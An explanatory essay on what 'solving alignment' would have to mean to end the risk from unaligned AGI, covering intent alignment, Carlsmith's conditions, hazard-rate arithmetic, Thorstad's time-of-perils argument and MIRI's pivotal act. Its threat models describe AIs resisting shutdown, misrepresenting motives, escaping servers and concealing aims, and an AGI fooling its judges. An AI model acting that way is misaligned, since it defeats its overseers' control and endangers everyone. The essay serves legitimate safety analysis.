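# Can solving AI alignment be defined so that it ends the risk from unaligned AGI?

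## What solving alignment usually means, and what the strong sense adds

AI alignment is the field of research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with "human intentions, values, or norms". The humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole, depending on the context. Researchers who talk of *solving* alignment usually mean learning how to build powerful systems with this property.

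In a stronger sense, "solving alignment" describes the state of the world rather than any one machine. Humanity has solved alignment in this sense when unaligned artificial general intelligence is no longer a risk, no matter who might try to build it. People who expect a solution to alignment to keep them alive are relying on the strong sense, but most definitions require much less.

### The terms

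Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith excludes from this comparison tasks such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be much better than a competent person. He calls a system that barely meets the definition a "minimal superintelligence", and much more capable systems may be possible.

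An unaligned AGI is one whose aims conflict with human survival or human control. It can come about by accident, when the builders wanted a helpful system but training produced something else, or on purpose, when the builder wanted a destructive one. The two cases need different remedies, and several definitions of solving alignment cover only the accidental case.

Loss of control is the worst form of accident. Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its motives, escaping from the computers it runs on or taking resources without permission. Loss of control occurs if this happens on such a scale, and people and better-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs come to hold most of the power in the world and people lose their say in it or their lives. The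 AIs would not have to conspire, because many AIs with unrelated aims could go rogue separately and people would still lose their power, even if the AIs kept fighting and trading among themselves. Power that people hand over freely does not count as loss of control in this sense. Neither does the case of a doomsday cult whose AI sets out to destroy the world, since the cult intended that.

Under other definitions, much less counts as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected a number of them and found no consensus. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which concerns one model and the people overseeing it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the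 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, likewise take the perspective of a developer who can no longer predict or steer a system. Carlsmith's definition is about who runs the planet, and "loss of control" has that larger meaning from here on.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence comes from systems available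 up to mid-2025, so it doesn't cover the most advanced systems now.

### One aligned system in an unsafe world

The best-known narrow definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he described an intent-aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do".

Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do and leaves open how much it knows or how well it performs. A devoted human assistant can misread an instruction or miss a side effect, and so can an intent-aligned AI. Such an AI can even try in good faith to help its operator design a successor and end up producing an unaligned one.

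The definition is also relative to a person or group. Uuk and colleagues make this explicit by calling a system aligned *to a party* if it pursues the objectives that the party intends to pursue. So the cult's world-destroying AGI, if it works as ordered, has perfect intent alignment to the cult, even though it endangers everyone else.

Suppose laboratory A builds the first AGI and aligns it perfectly, and its operators are decent people. The system does what they want, tells them the truth and lets them switch it off. By Christiano's definition, A has succeeded completely.

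A year later laboratory B, which is smaller and in a hurry, finishes its own AGI. B does not use A's method, perhaps because A kept it secret, because it costs more than B is willing to pay, or because B's engineers think the risk is exaggerated. During training, B's system develops aims that nobody intended and a tendency to conceal them. A few weeks after launch, it is running on servers that B does not own and is acquiring more.

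B's launch does not change A's AGI, so A's alignment work has not failed, but the world is in serious trouble anyway. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also notes that one lab may try to align its AGI while a less careful lab creates an unaligned one.

A's AGI might be able to deal with B's, depending on how early A notices it, how much computing power and money each side has, whether attack is easier than defence, and what governments let A do. These factors are separate from whether A's system is trying to do what A wants.

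Even if each AGI project is very likely to produce an aligned system, the risk of catastrophe can be high when there are many projects. Suppose each project has a 99 percent chance of success, projects succeed or fail independently, and a single unaligned AGI is enough for catastrophe. The chance that all *n* projects succeed is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 99 percent for one project but about 37 percent for a hundred. These assumptions are crude. Laboratories copy each other's methods, so failures would tend to cluster, and a world with many aligned AGIs might well survive one unaligned one. Still, we can't infer how safe the world is from the success rate per system without knowing how many systems people will build and what happens when one goes wrong.

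Public debate over whether alignment is "solved" is mostly about individual systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that parts of the problem are proving easier than feared while the hardest part remains untouched, and quotes a remark that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because present models are not really superhuman. The dispute is over whether A's methods will keep working as A's systems get stronger. That is important, but even if they do, A may have done nothing about B.

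### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith's account of solving the problem has more parts than Christiano's and takes in some of the surrounding world. It has four conditions:

- **Safety:** no loss of control has occurred.
- **Benefits:** people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- **Creation:** somebody has built superintelligent AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of fairly long-term objectives.
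- **Elicitation:** people have become able to get those agents to use their main beneficial capabilities, safely, performing about as well as agents who were trying their hardest.

"Safety" here means only safety from loss of control, so it doesn't cover misuse by people. "Access" is also a weak requirement. The Benefits condition holds even if people could cure cancer with superintelligent help and choose not to, or if a totalitarian regime has the access and uses it badly.

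Carlsmith requires that people can safely get the work done, whatever the AI's motives, whereas Christiano requires a particular motive. People may manage this partly by limiting the AI's options. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that developers might keep control of an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures.

Failing on Safety means failing on the alignment problem. Carlsmith distinguishes three of the ways to avoid failure, based on what people have built and what they can do with it. All three assume that no loss of control has occurred.

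| | Do superintelligent agents exist? | Can people safely elicit their main capabilities? | Do people have the main benefits within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | The question does not arise | Perhaps, by other means |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions | Perhaps, with other means filling the gap |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

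The "other means" include AI that does not act as an agent, agents with a narrow range of skills, and enhanced human minds. A laboratory that has a superintelligence but dares to use it only for mathematics research is handling the problem, while a civilisation that never builds one is avoiding it. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that the world was then avoiding it, "though perhaps, not for much longer". He calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept the second if necessary.

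The last row is the most relevant to laboratory B. Solving the problem in this sense does not make B harmless, as Carlsmith himself says. He names five stricter standards that a definition could have included but adopts none of them, mainly because he wants to keep to the technical problem and distrusts attempts to settle the whole future in advance.

### Five stricter standards

Complete alignment is the most one could ask of a single system. A completely aligned superintelligence fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection, whether its designers wrote those values in directly or pointed it towards the reflection itself. Even so, it does not remove the risk, because A could have such a system and B could still build its own AGI. If A gave its AGI the power to stop B, the AGI might use that power wisely. The risk would then have ended because of the power and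 how the AGI used it, since good values alone would not have stopped B.

Safety at all scales requires A to be in a position to move safely from a minimal superintelligence to the most powerful AI agents that anyone could ever build. This would remove the danger that A's methods work on this year's system but fail on a later, more powerful one. A builder who lacks those methods or ignores them would still be dangerous.

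Fully competitive safety also requires that A be able to scale up safely while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals. The alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or lost performance involved in building a safe system instead of an unsafe one, must therefore be very low. This does change B's situation, because a hurried laboratory would have little reason to skip safety and a careful one need not fall behind. The standard would probably remove a good deal of the risk, but not the risk from builders who have not heard of the method, do not believe in the danger, or want the danger. Carlsmith notes that the ordinary incentive to avoid loss of control does not apply to people who aim only to build the most powerful system possible, whether or not it is aligned to anything.

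These three standards describe what a builder has made or could make, while near-term safety concerns what happens in the world. It requires that no loss of control occur for some loosely defined period, such as the first few decades after the first superintelligences. People who talk of "stabilizing the situation" or "ending the acute risk period" often mean something like this. The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an unaligned AGI and nothing reliably prevents it.

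As worded, though, near-term safety requires only that the bad outcome not happen, so a world could achieve it by luck. If the risk of loss of control is one in ten in each of three decades, the world has about a 73 percent chance of meeting the standard, and the danger may be just as great at the end of the thirty years as at the start.

Carlsmith's definition does not guarantee even this much. His four conditions describe a single moment, when one actor has gained safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence and no loss of control has happened yet. He lists ways things could still go badly after that. A rogue AI may already be loose. The actor with the solution may have too little power relative to more reckless actors, even with superintelligence. Or its way of staying safe may be too slow or too expensive for it to keep up in an ongoing race. A laboratory could meet every condition,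 be overpowered days later, and still have solved the alignment problem by this definition.

Carlsmith counts this as a solution, odd as that sounds, because of the benefits he most wants from solving the problem. He calls them transition benefits, meaning safe, superintelligent help with designing the next generation of AI, with coordination between governments and companies, and with the threat from incautious actors. A's success gives it an extremely capable adviser on how to deal with B, though there may not be enough time left to act on the advice.

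Permanent safety is the standard nearest to the strong sense. It requires a world that is perpetually secure from loss of control. Carlsmith thinks a world could meet this standard either because people know how to build ever more powerful systems safely and competitively enough for the rivalry they actually face, or because nobody is building them. A world that had enforced a lasting halt would therefore be permanently safe even if it had no aligned superintelligence. So alignment in the narrow sense is not strictly necessary for security, and A's case showed that it is not sufficient either.

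Permanent safety would, by definition, end the accidental part of the risk from unaligned AGI. It might not end the deliberate part, because loss of control in Carlsmith's sense covers only AIs whose power-seeking nobody intended. A world could in principle be secure against every rogue system for all time and still fall to the cult's AGI, which did what its makers asked. The strong sense has to cover both kinds of risk. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's later essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* comes closer to this by proposing the word "endgame" for a condition in which AI poses only a negligible existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to work out carefully what to do next. That definition covers both AIs that are dangerous by accident and AIs built as weapons.

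"Strong alignment" is not an established name for this condition of the world. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) uses the term differently, to mean a language model's real understanding of human values, people's intentions and what actions cause.

The strong sense has an obvious weakness. If humanity has solved alignment when unaligned AGI is no longer a risk, a critic can object that the definition merely restates the goal. A useful definition has to describe the safe condition without assuming a solution, and distinguish a secure world from one that has only been lucky. It also has to hold for every possible builder, including those who mean harm and those not yet born. The remaining questions are whether anyone can state such a condition without circularity and, if so, whether there is any way to bring it about.

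## Defining strong alignment as a state of the world

Strong alignment has to be defined as a condition that is true or false of the whole world on a given date. The condition should be false if laboratory B is free to launch its unaligned AGI. It should be true if people have little to fear from unaligned AGI, whatever the reason.

### Four candidates

The least demanding definition is that *a method exists for aligning one AGI*. Researchers who argue over whether alignment is solved usually mean something like this. But as the case of B showed, a method can exist without every builder using it, and this definition allows any number of builders like B.

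A stricter candidate is that *every AGI that anyone ever builds is aligned*. This covers B and all of B's successors, but it depends only on what happens, not on what could easily have happened. Suppose B runs out of money just before launching a dangerous system, and similar accidents stop everyone else who would have launched one. Every AGI ever built in that world is aligned, yet the people living in it had good reason to be afraid. A world can also fail the condition permanently without anyone being in danger, for example if a researcher trains an unaligned AGI on an isolated computer, notices the problem and deletes it.

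One could allow for such failures and require only that *an unaligned AGI, if someone builds it, cannot cause a catastrophe*. A world with excellent defences would meet this definition even if careless people kept launching unaligned AGIs. But a world without defences that had permanently and effectively halted AGI development would not meet it, because an unaligned AGI would be lethal there in the unlikely event that someone built one. It seems wrong to call that world unsafe. "Cannot" is also too strong, since no defence is perfect. If it means "almost certainly will not", the definition needs to specify a probability and a period of time.

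The remaining candidate, which supplies both, is that *the total probability of catastrophe from unaligned AGI, from now on, stays below a stated bound*, such as 1 percent. A catastrophe here means human extinction, or a world in which AI systems hold most of the power and people have lost theirs without agreeing to it. The halted world and the well-defended world can both pass this test. The lucky world fails because the probability of catastrophe was high, even though no catastrophe occurred. "Strong alignment" has this meaning from here on.

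The probability in this definition must be conditional on no other catastrophe happening first. Otherwise, a nuclear war that ended civilisation would count as solving alignment, because it would bring the risk from AGI close to zero.

The definition still leaves open how to bring the condition about, how to estimate the probability, and what the bound should be. Choosing the bound is partly a moral question, because a one percent risk to eight billion lives means eighty million expected deaths, before counting anyone born later.

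### A danger that comes once or a danger that lasts

The difficulty of staying under the bound depends on whether people face the danger once or keep facing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, explains it. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Other things being equal, it is therefore worth leaving a risky state quickly, but there is no general reason to hurry or delay a risky step.

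The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That is a fair description of the first AGI, which humanity builds only once. But the acute risk period is a state risk, because after A has succeeded, B and everyone else can still build an unaligned AGI, and the danger lasts for as long as they can.

Suppose the first AGI carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and later builders add a further 0.1 percent chance each year. If the first AGI were the only danger, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. With the added risk from later builders, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 33 percent.

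A long series of risky steps can amount to a state of ongoing risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a model by Charles Jones in which developing a dangerous technology is like a round of Russian roulette. If the risk of each round does not depend on how many others happen at the same time, bringing the rounds forward does not change the chance of surviving them all, but skipping later rounds raises the chance of survival. AGI projects could be rounds of this kind. With several projects every year, people would face a steady yearly risk, which would end only when the projects stopped or became harmless.

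Standing still is not necessarily safe either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk in 1924 may have been much lower than today's, but people would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a catastrophe would presumably occur. Taking a dangerous step can get the world out of a dangerous state. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people now alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Someone weighing that operation would want to know the risk of the surgery and how long the patient could expect to live afterwards. The bound likewise covers both the risk of developing superintelligence and the risk that remains afterwards.

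### How fast the risk has to fall

Strong alignment is existential security against one source of risk, unaligned AGI. In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a dystopia without escape.

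Ord proposes treating the total risk over humanity's whole future as a budget, of which each generation may use only a little. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers an impossible and perhaps counterproductive target.

The arithmetic uses the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, provided none has happened before. Write r₁ for the hazard in the first year, r₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* years is then

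(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

For small hazards, this product is close to e to the power of minus the sum of the hazards. The chance of surviving for ever is zero if the sum grows without limit, but above zero if the sum approaches a finite number and no single year brings certain catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the same rule for a hazard that varies continuously over time.

| Hazard per year | Sum over all time | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
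|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 1% at first, falling steadily so that it halves every ten years | 0.149 | 86% | 86% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% …) | Infinite | 93% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the square of that number (1%, 0.25%, 0.11% …) | 0.016 | 98% | 98% |

The constant hazard ends up far more dangerous than the one that halves, even though it starts out ten times lower. Ord makes the same point using risk per century. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it started at 1 percent and people cut it by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little over 90 percent.

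A falling hazard is not always enough for survival. In the third row, the hazard falls every year, but the sum is still infinite. The fall does not have to be exponential, however. In the last row, the hazard falls more slowly than any exponential, and humanity very probably survives. The philosopher David Thorstad, replying to comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gave a stricter condition than necessary when he wrote that in most models survival requires the risk to keep decaying at exponential speed or faster.

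These results are about survival over infinite time, so some of them are misleading. In the third row, the probability of surviving forever is zero, but the chance of survival stays above one half for more than 10²⁹ years. *What is existential security* makes a similar point about constant risks. If the stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1 percent. A finite sum can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If the risks sum to 5, humanity has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving.

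A useful bound on risk must therefore specify a period, and the total risk over that period must stay below the bound. The risk of extinction from natural causes gives a rough limit on how long the period can sensibly be. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes threaten human extinction with a probability below one in 870,000 per year. If the probability were that high, the cumulative risk from natural catastrophes alone would reach 1 percent in about 8,700 years. Requiring the risk from AGI to stay below 1 percent over a billion years would therefore demand more safety from AGI than anyone has from volcanoes and asteroids.

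The table also shows how a world can become strongly aligned at a particular date. In the second row, the total risk at the start is 14 percent, well over a bound of 1 percent. After about forty years the hazard has halved four times, and the remaining risk is less than 1 percent. If people have survived until then, the world is strongly aligned from that point on, even though getting there was dangerous.

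### An obedient AGI that destroys the world

The definition must specify which AGIs count as unaligned. The doomsday cult's AGI does what its builders want, so Carlsmith would not say it had gone rogue. In a milder example he gives, a dictator hands the army to an AI general, which invades a neighbouring country as ordered. The general would go rogue only if it started to ignore the dictator's instructions or refused to give the army back.

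This is sensible for his purpose, because he is asking how to get AI systems to behave as their designers intend. But a definition of a safe world has to count an AGI as unaligned whenever its aims conflict with human survival or human control, no matter who wanted it to have those aims. The cult's AGI is both intent-aligned to the cult and unaligned in this sense, because the first term describes its relation to the cult and the second its relation to humanity.

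Counting both accidental and deliberate cases also avoids some disputes about intention that are hard to settle. Carlsmith describes a laboratory that writes a document of principles for its AI. Read literally, the document implies that the AI should lie about its own safety-relevant properties in some unusual situation, such as questioning by a terrorist. The writers never thought of that situation, so it is hard to say what they intended. He thinks most dangerous cases are clearer, because the writers would have rejected the behaviour after a moment's reflection, but some unclear cases would remain. Someone estimating the total risk does not need to resolve them.

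Under this definition, a strongly aligned world could still suffer from tyranny and ordinary misuse of AI. The dictator's general is not an unaligned AGI as long as its orders are to conquer a neighbour rather than to end human survival or human control, because a human, however bad, is still in charge. An AGI that innocently answers a poisoner's chemistry question is not unaligned either, because it has no aims that conflict with anyone's survival.

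### Fewer dangerous systems, or less danger from each

The hazard r can fall because people build fewer unaligned, takeover-capable systems or because each one is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A takeover-capable system is one that could cause loss of control or human extinction if nothing stopped it. Let L be the average number of unaligned, takeover-capable systems built in a year, and let q be the chance that each one causes a catastrophe. If the systems succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is about (1 − q)^L, and when the risk is small, r is about L × q. This split is a way to compare proposals, not a result from the literature.

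Suppose people build two such systems a year and each has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The hazard is then 0.1 percent a year, as in the first row of the table. To make it a hundred times smaller, people could cut the number of dangerous systems to one every fifty years, or keep building two a year but improve their defences until each had a one in 200,000 chance. Making both the number of systems and the chance per system ten times smaller would have the same effect.

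Prevention lowers L, and the sum is the same whether inspectors or an aligned AGI close the project. Universal adoption of a safe method also lowers L, because fewer AGIs turn out unaligned even if people build as many as before. Defence lowers q, because the unaligned systems still exist but do less harm.

L has an accidental part and a deliberate part, and adopting a safe method reduces only the accidental part. Suppose nineteen of every twenty unaligned systems are accidents and one is built deliberately as a weapon. If every builder without destructive aims used a perfect safe method that cost nothing, L would fall from 2 to 0.1 and the hazard would drop to 0.005 percent a year. This twentyfold reduction would still leave a cumulative risk of nearly 5 percent over a thousand years.

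A bound of 1 percent means that L × q, summed over all years, can be at most about 0.01. If every unaligned takeover-capable system is sure to win, the expected number of such systems can be at most 0.01. If each has a one in a thousand chance of winning, ten systems reach the bound, which takes five years at two systems a year. Defence at a constant level therefore delays the point at which the risk exceeds the bound. To stay under it for long, people must keep improving the defence or keep the number of dangerous systems down.

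The two factors are connected in ways that their product doesn't show. A ban on AGI may lower L but leave everybody without an AGI to defend them, so q would be close to 1 for one group that broke the ban. Widespread adoption of a safe method would produce many aligned AGIs, which might lower q as well. The risks from several unaligned systems would not be independent if the systems could help one another or exhaust the defenders. Some systems might hide for decades before acting, which would delay the hazard without removing it from the total.

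A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* explains why q matters so much as the number of people and projects grows. A larger civilisation is safer if extinction requires every part of it to fail separately, but it is in more danger if one person who wants to destroy everything can do so, because it is more likely to contain such a person. The commenter thinks that a world where one person is enough would need extremely strong coordination and governance. AGI puts humanity in that kind of world if q is near 1.

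### Is the definition circular?

A critic could accept all the arithmetic and still call the definition empty. If "solving alignment" means that the probability of catastrophe is below 1 percent, then "solving alignment would make us safe" is true by definition, like "curing the patient would make him well". Researchers can't learn from it how to make catastrophe that unlikely.

The criticism is right about the sentence, which can mislead people. Someone may say that solving alignment would end the risk, which is true by definition in the strong sense, and then ask for support for research that could solve alignment only in the weak sense. Solving it in the weak sense may well not end the risk, but the argument sounds consistent because it uses "solving alignment" for both.

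Still, people often define a goal by its result, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes the goal for a plan. The bound describes the goal. A plan needs a separate condition that people could bring about, and an argument that this condition would keep the risk below the bound. The claim "if the condition holds, the risk stays below 1 percent" is then no longer true by definition, and evidence can count against it.

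The condition has to be one that people can describe without mentioning the outcome. This is harder than it looks, because the word "enough" often brings the outcome back in. *State space of x risk trajectories* describes stably good futures as ones in which society has achieved "enough wisdom and coordination" to guarantee itself against existential risks, so "enough" means whatever amount provides the guarantee. Carlsmith's "adequately competitive safety" has the same structure, since it requires the alignment tax to be low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. He does not offer it as a recipe, and notes that it follows from his Safety condition. Two conditions that don't mention catastrophe are "inspectors have access to every data centre above a certain size and can shut it down" and "the safe method adds less than 1 percent to the cost of an AGI, and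 every builder uses it". A person could believe that either one held and still think the world was in danger, so whether it would prevent catastrophe is open to argument.

People must also be able to check whether the condition holds before a catastrophe shows that it does not. "No AGI anywhere is concealing its aims" does not mention the outcome, but a system that concealed its aims well would look just like one that had nothing to hide. L has the same weakness, since B may sincerely believe that its system is aligned when it is not. Conditions about chips, buildings or prices are easier to check, but they are less closely tied to the risk from unaligned AGI. An inspector can verify that no unlicensed data centre has more than a certain number of chips, but that proves little once somebody discovers how to build an AGI with fewer.

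People also have to be able to reach the condition from where they are now. If humanity forgot how to make computers, the risk would be gone, but no one has a way of bringing that about that others would agree to. The risk of getting there matters too. A plan with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would be terrible even if success meant a perfectly safe, strongly aligned world. Ord allows for this by dividing the work in two. Humanity has to *preserve* its potential by getting through the next few decades, and *protect* it with lasting safeguards. He wants to reduce the sum of the two risks.

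### The time of perils has to end

Many people want strong alignment because of the immense future it might secure. Thorstad has shown that this reason depends on a strong assumption.

The assumption is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad (2023) traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. Under this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a model that leaves the hypothesis out. In this model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth four centuries at a risk of 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1 percent.

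Suppose that somebody halves the risk for this century but doesn't change it for later centuries. In this model the action is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, because two effects cancel exactly. When the risk is higher, people are more likely to need rescuing, but they gain less from being rescued because they face the same risk again in the next century.

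The result changes if the danger ends. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20 percent per century during the perilous period and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01 percent per century, the reduction is worth 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1 percent, the reduction is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the reduction is worth about a tenth of a century at every later risk he tries, down to 0.01 percent. He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time.

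So the perilous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. A treaty that reduced the danger from AGI for thirty years and then lapsed would save many lives in expectation, which is reason enough to want it, but it would not secure an astronomically large future. Strong alignment alone would not secure one either if other dangers stayed high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the common errors in calculating the value of reducing existential risk. If the total risk were 20 percent per century and strong alignment cut it to 10 percent, the expected future in Thorstad's simple model would grow from four centuries to nine.

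Thorstad doubts there are good reasons to expect a lasting fall in risk. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting and so caring about everyone's survival instead of one nation's. He replies that the largest nations already contain so much of the world's population that uniting could make the problem at most twenty times as important to decision-makers, which is far too little to support the argument.

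He takes an economic argument more seriously. As societies get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In an early version of the argument, Aschenbrenner predicted that risk would rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objected that in this model, danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. He added that safety technology can itself be dangerous (a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at the Earth) and that governments tend to underspend on protection that mostly benefits other countries and later generations.

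In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuild the model so that technology raises the hazard and a planner can lower it by giving up consumption. They find that the risk can still rise and then fall, even if the planner cares little about the distant future, and they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. It addresses his complaint about consumption, but it still has a planner who chooses the policy for everyone, and laboratory B is a problem because no such planner exists.

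Commenters on Thorstad's forum post disagreed about how surprising the time of perils would be. One argued that humanity's long history rules out the risk having always been high. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no reason to think a fall much less likely. Another replied that Thorstad disputes a narrower claim, that the risk will fall soon and very far, and that many simple patterns of change over time would keep it high. The second commenter also thought it a mistake to weigh such patterns without carefully considering technology, because technology drives the risk.

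In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says the conceptual and empirical questions about AI are too difficult to address in a paper.

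## The view that the first aligned AGI could end the risk by preventing others

If laboratory A has an aligned AGI and laboratory B is about to launch an unaligned one, the most direct plan for making the world safe is for A to use its AGI to stop B and anyone who tries the same thing later. The best-known defenders of this plan are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares. They think A has solved alignment only if its AGI behaves well and A can use it to end the acute risk period.

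### Why a safe system is not enough

Building a safe AI is easy if it doesn't have to do anything. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is safe but won't stop a careless laboratory from catching up six months later. An AGI that A keeps isolated and uses only to prove theorems is more capable than a sponge, but it doesn't stop B's launch either.

Yudkowsky also thinks that A would have little time. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI. In 2022 he guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the first could. Even if the largest companies all agreed to hold back, smaller ones would eventually build AGI unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He did not expect this, although others think that law could achieve something like it.

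Yudkowsky is much less demanding about how safe the AGI has to be. He would accept one that could do the job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, whereas the definition of strong alignment sets a 1 percent bound. He would take that risk because he expects almost certain death for everybody otherwise. He also thinks that engineers who could get the risk below 50 percent could get it below 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

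### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is an action A takes with its AGI's help that ends the acute risk period. MIRI's researchers sometimes use the term more broadly, for anything that drastically raises humanity's chances. For example, suppose an AGI scanned the brains of fifty researchers and ran them on computers at ten thousand times normal speed. B could still launch, but the researchers would have almost two centuries to work on alignment for every week that passed outside.

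The usual toy example of a pivotal act is burning every graphics processing unit (GPU) in the world. Companies train and run most large AI models on these chips, so B couldn't finish its AGI without finding or making new ones. CeSIA calls the example simplistic. Yudkowsky chose it because it takes slightly more power than the real task probably would, and because he could honestly say he wasn't advocating it. The example also lets people ask whether an alignment technique would work on an AGI strong enough to burn all the GPUs.

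Yudkowsky believes that no milder act by A would be enough. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous can't do much that people couldn't do without it, and people can't stop every AGI project today. An AI that could stop them all would have to defeat opponents about as capable as A's own staff, so it could probably defeat A's staff too. This is a good argument against plans such as using chatbots to improve public debate, which might be worthwhile but would leave B free to carry on. It is less convincing against plans that combine many modest contributions. Weak AI might make chips easier to track or a treaty easier to verify, and governments might then be able to stop every AGI project, which they can't do now.

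MIRI wanted to keep the AGI's task as small as possible. Its 2017 strategy works backwards from a good long-term future. People can't choose such a future wisely while they are in danger, so somebody has to end the acute risk period first. That takes some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was an AGI that carried out a few specified tasks in science and engineering. A would therefore need an aligned AGI with just enough ability for those tasks. A wouldn't have to teach the AGI everything people value, because people could work that out later without a deadline.

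One critic doubted that the small task is easier, because the word "undesirable" in "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" covers much of what people care about. The critic thought that the preferences of a given agent might have a neater mathematical description, so A might find it easier to build an AGI that works out what people want than one that safely obeys a narrow order. Yudkowsky answered that A would have to learn human preferences while its systems were still weak and hope that the result held for a dangerously strong one. The AGI could also fool the human judges. He considered this approach far harder than training the AGI to accept correction.

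CeSIA lists the strawberry test among the disputed requirements for a solution to alignment. In this test, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes enormous ability, and stopping afterwards shows that people can direct the AI. The researcher Alex Turner objects that the test may ask too much, since a system that does a variety of useful tasks might be all that anyone needs. He may be right about most AI systems, but a pivotal act is a lot like the strawberry test because the AGI has to do one huge and very specific thing without doing anything else that its operators would regret.

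### What would have to go right

For A's plan to end in strong alignment, five things have to happen:

1. A gets far enough ahead to act before anyone else has a dangerous AGI.
2. A's AGI is aligned well enough to do the task without killing people or seizing power.
3. The people in charge of the AGI decide to use it.
4. The act works and doesn't start a war.
5. The prevention lasts.

If each of these had an 80 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan would work about a third of the time. At 95 percent each, it would work about 77 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but even someone who completely trusts A's alignment team should still have doubts about the plan.

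A project that leads in AI research must still turn that lead into power before it can stop others. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, imagines an agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up. A six-month lead may be plenty if A's AGI can design and build new kinds of machines within weeks, but it may be almost useless if the AGI has to build factories and wait for experiments like everyone else. A also has to use some of its lead to work on safety. MIRI wanted a project with enough time to do that, tight secrecy, trustworthy leaders and a detailed understanding of how its AGI worked inside, but in 2017 it didn't believe that any such project existed.

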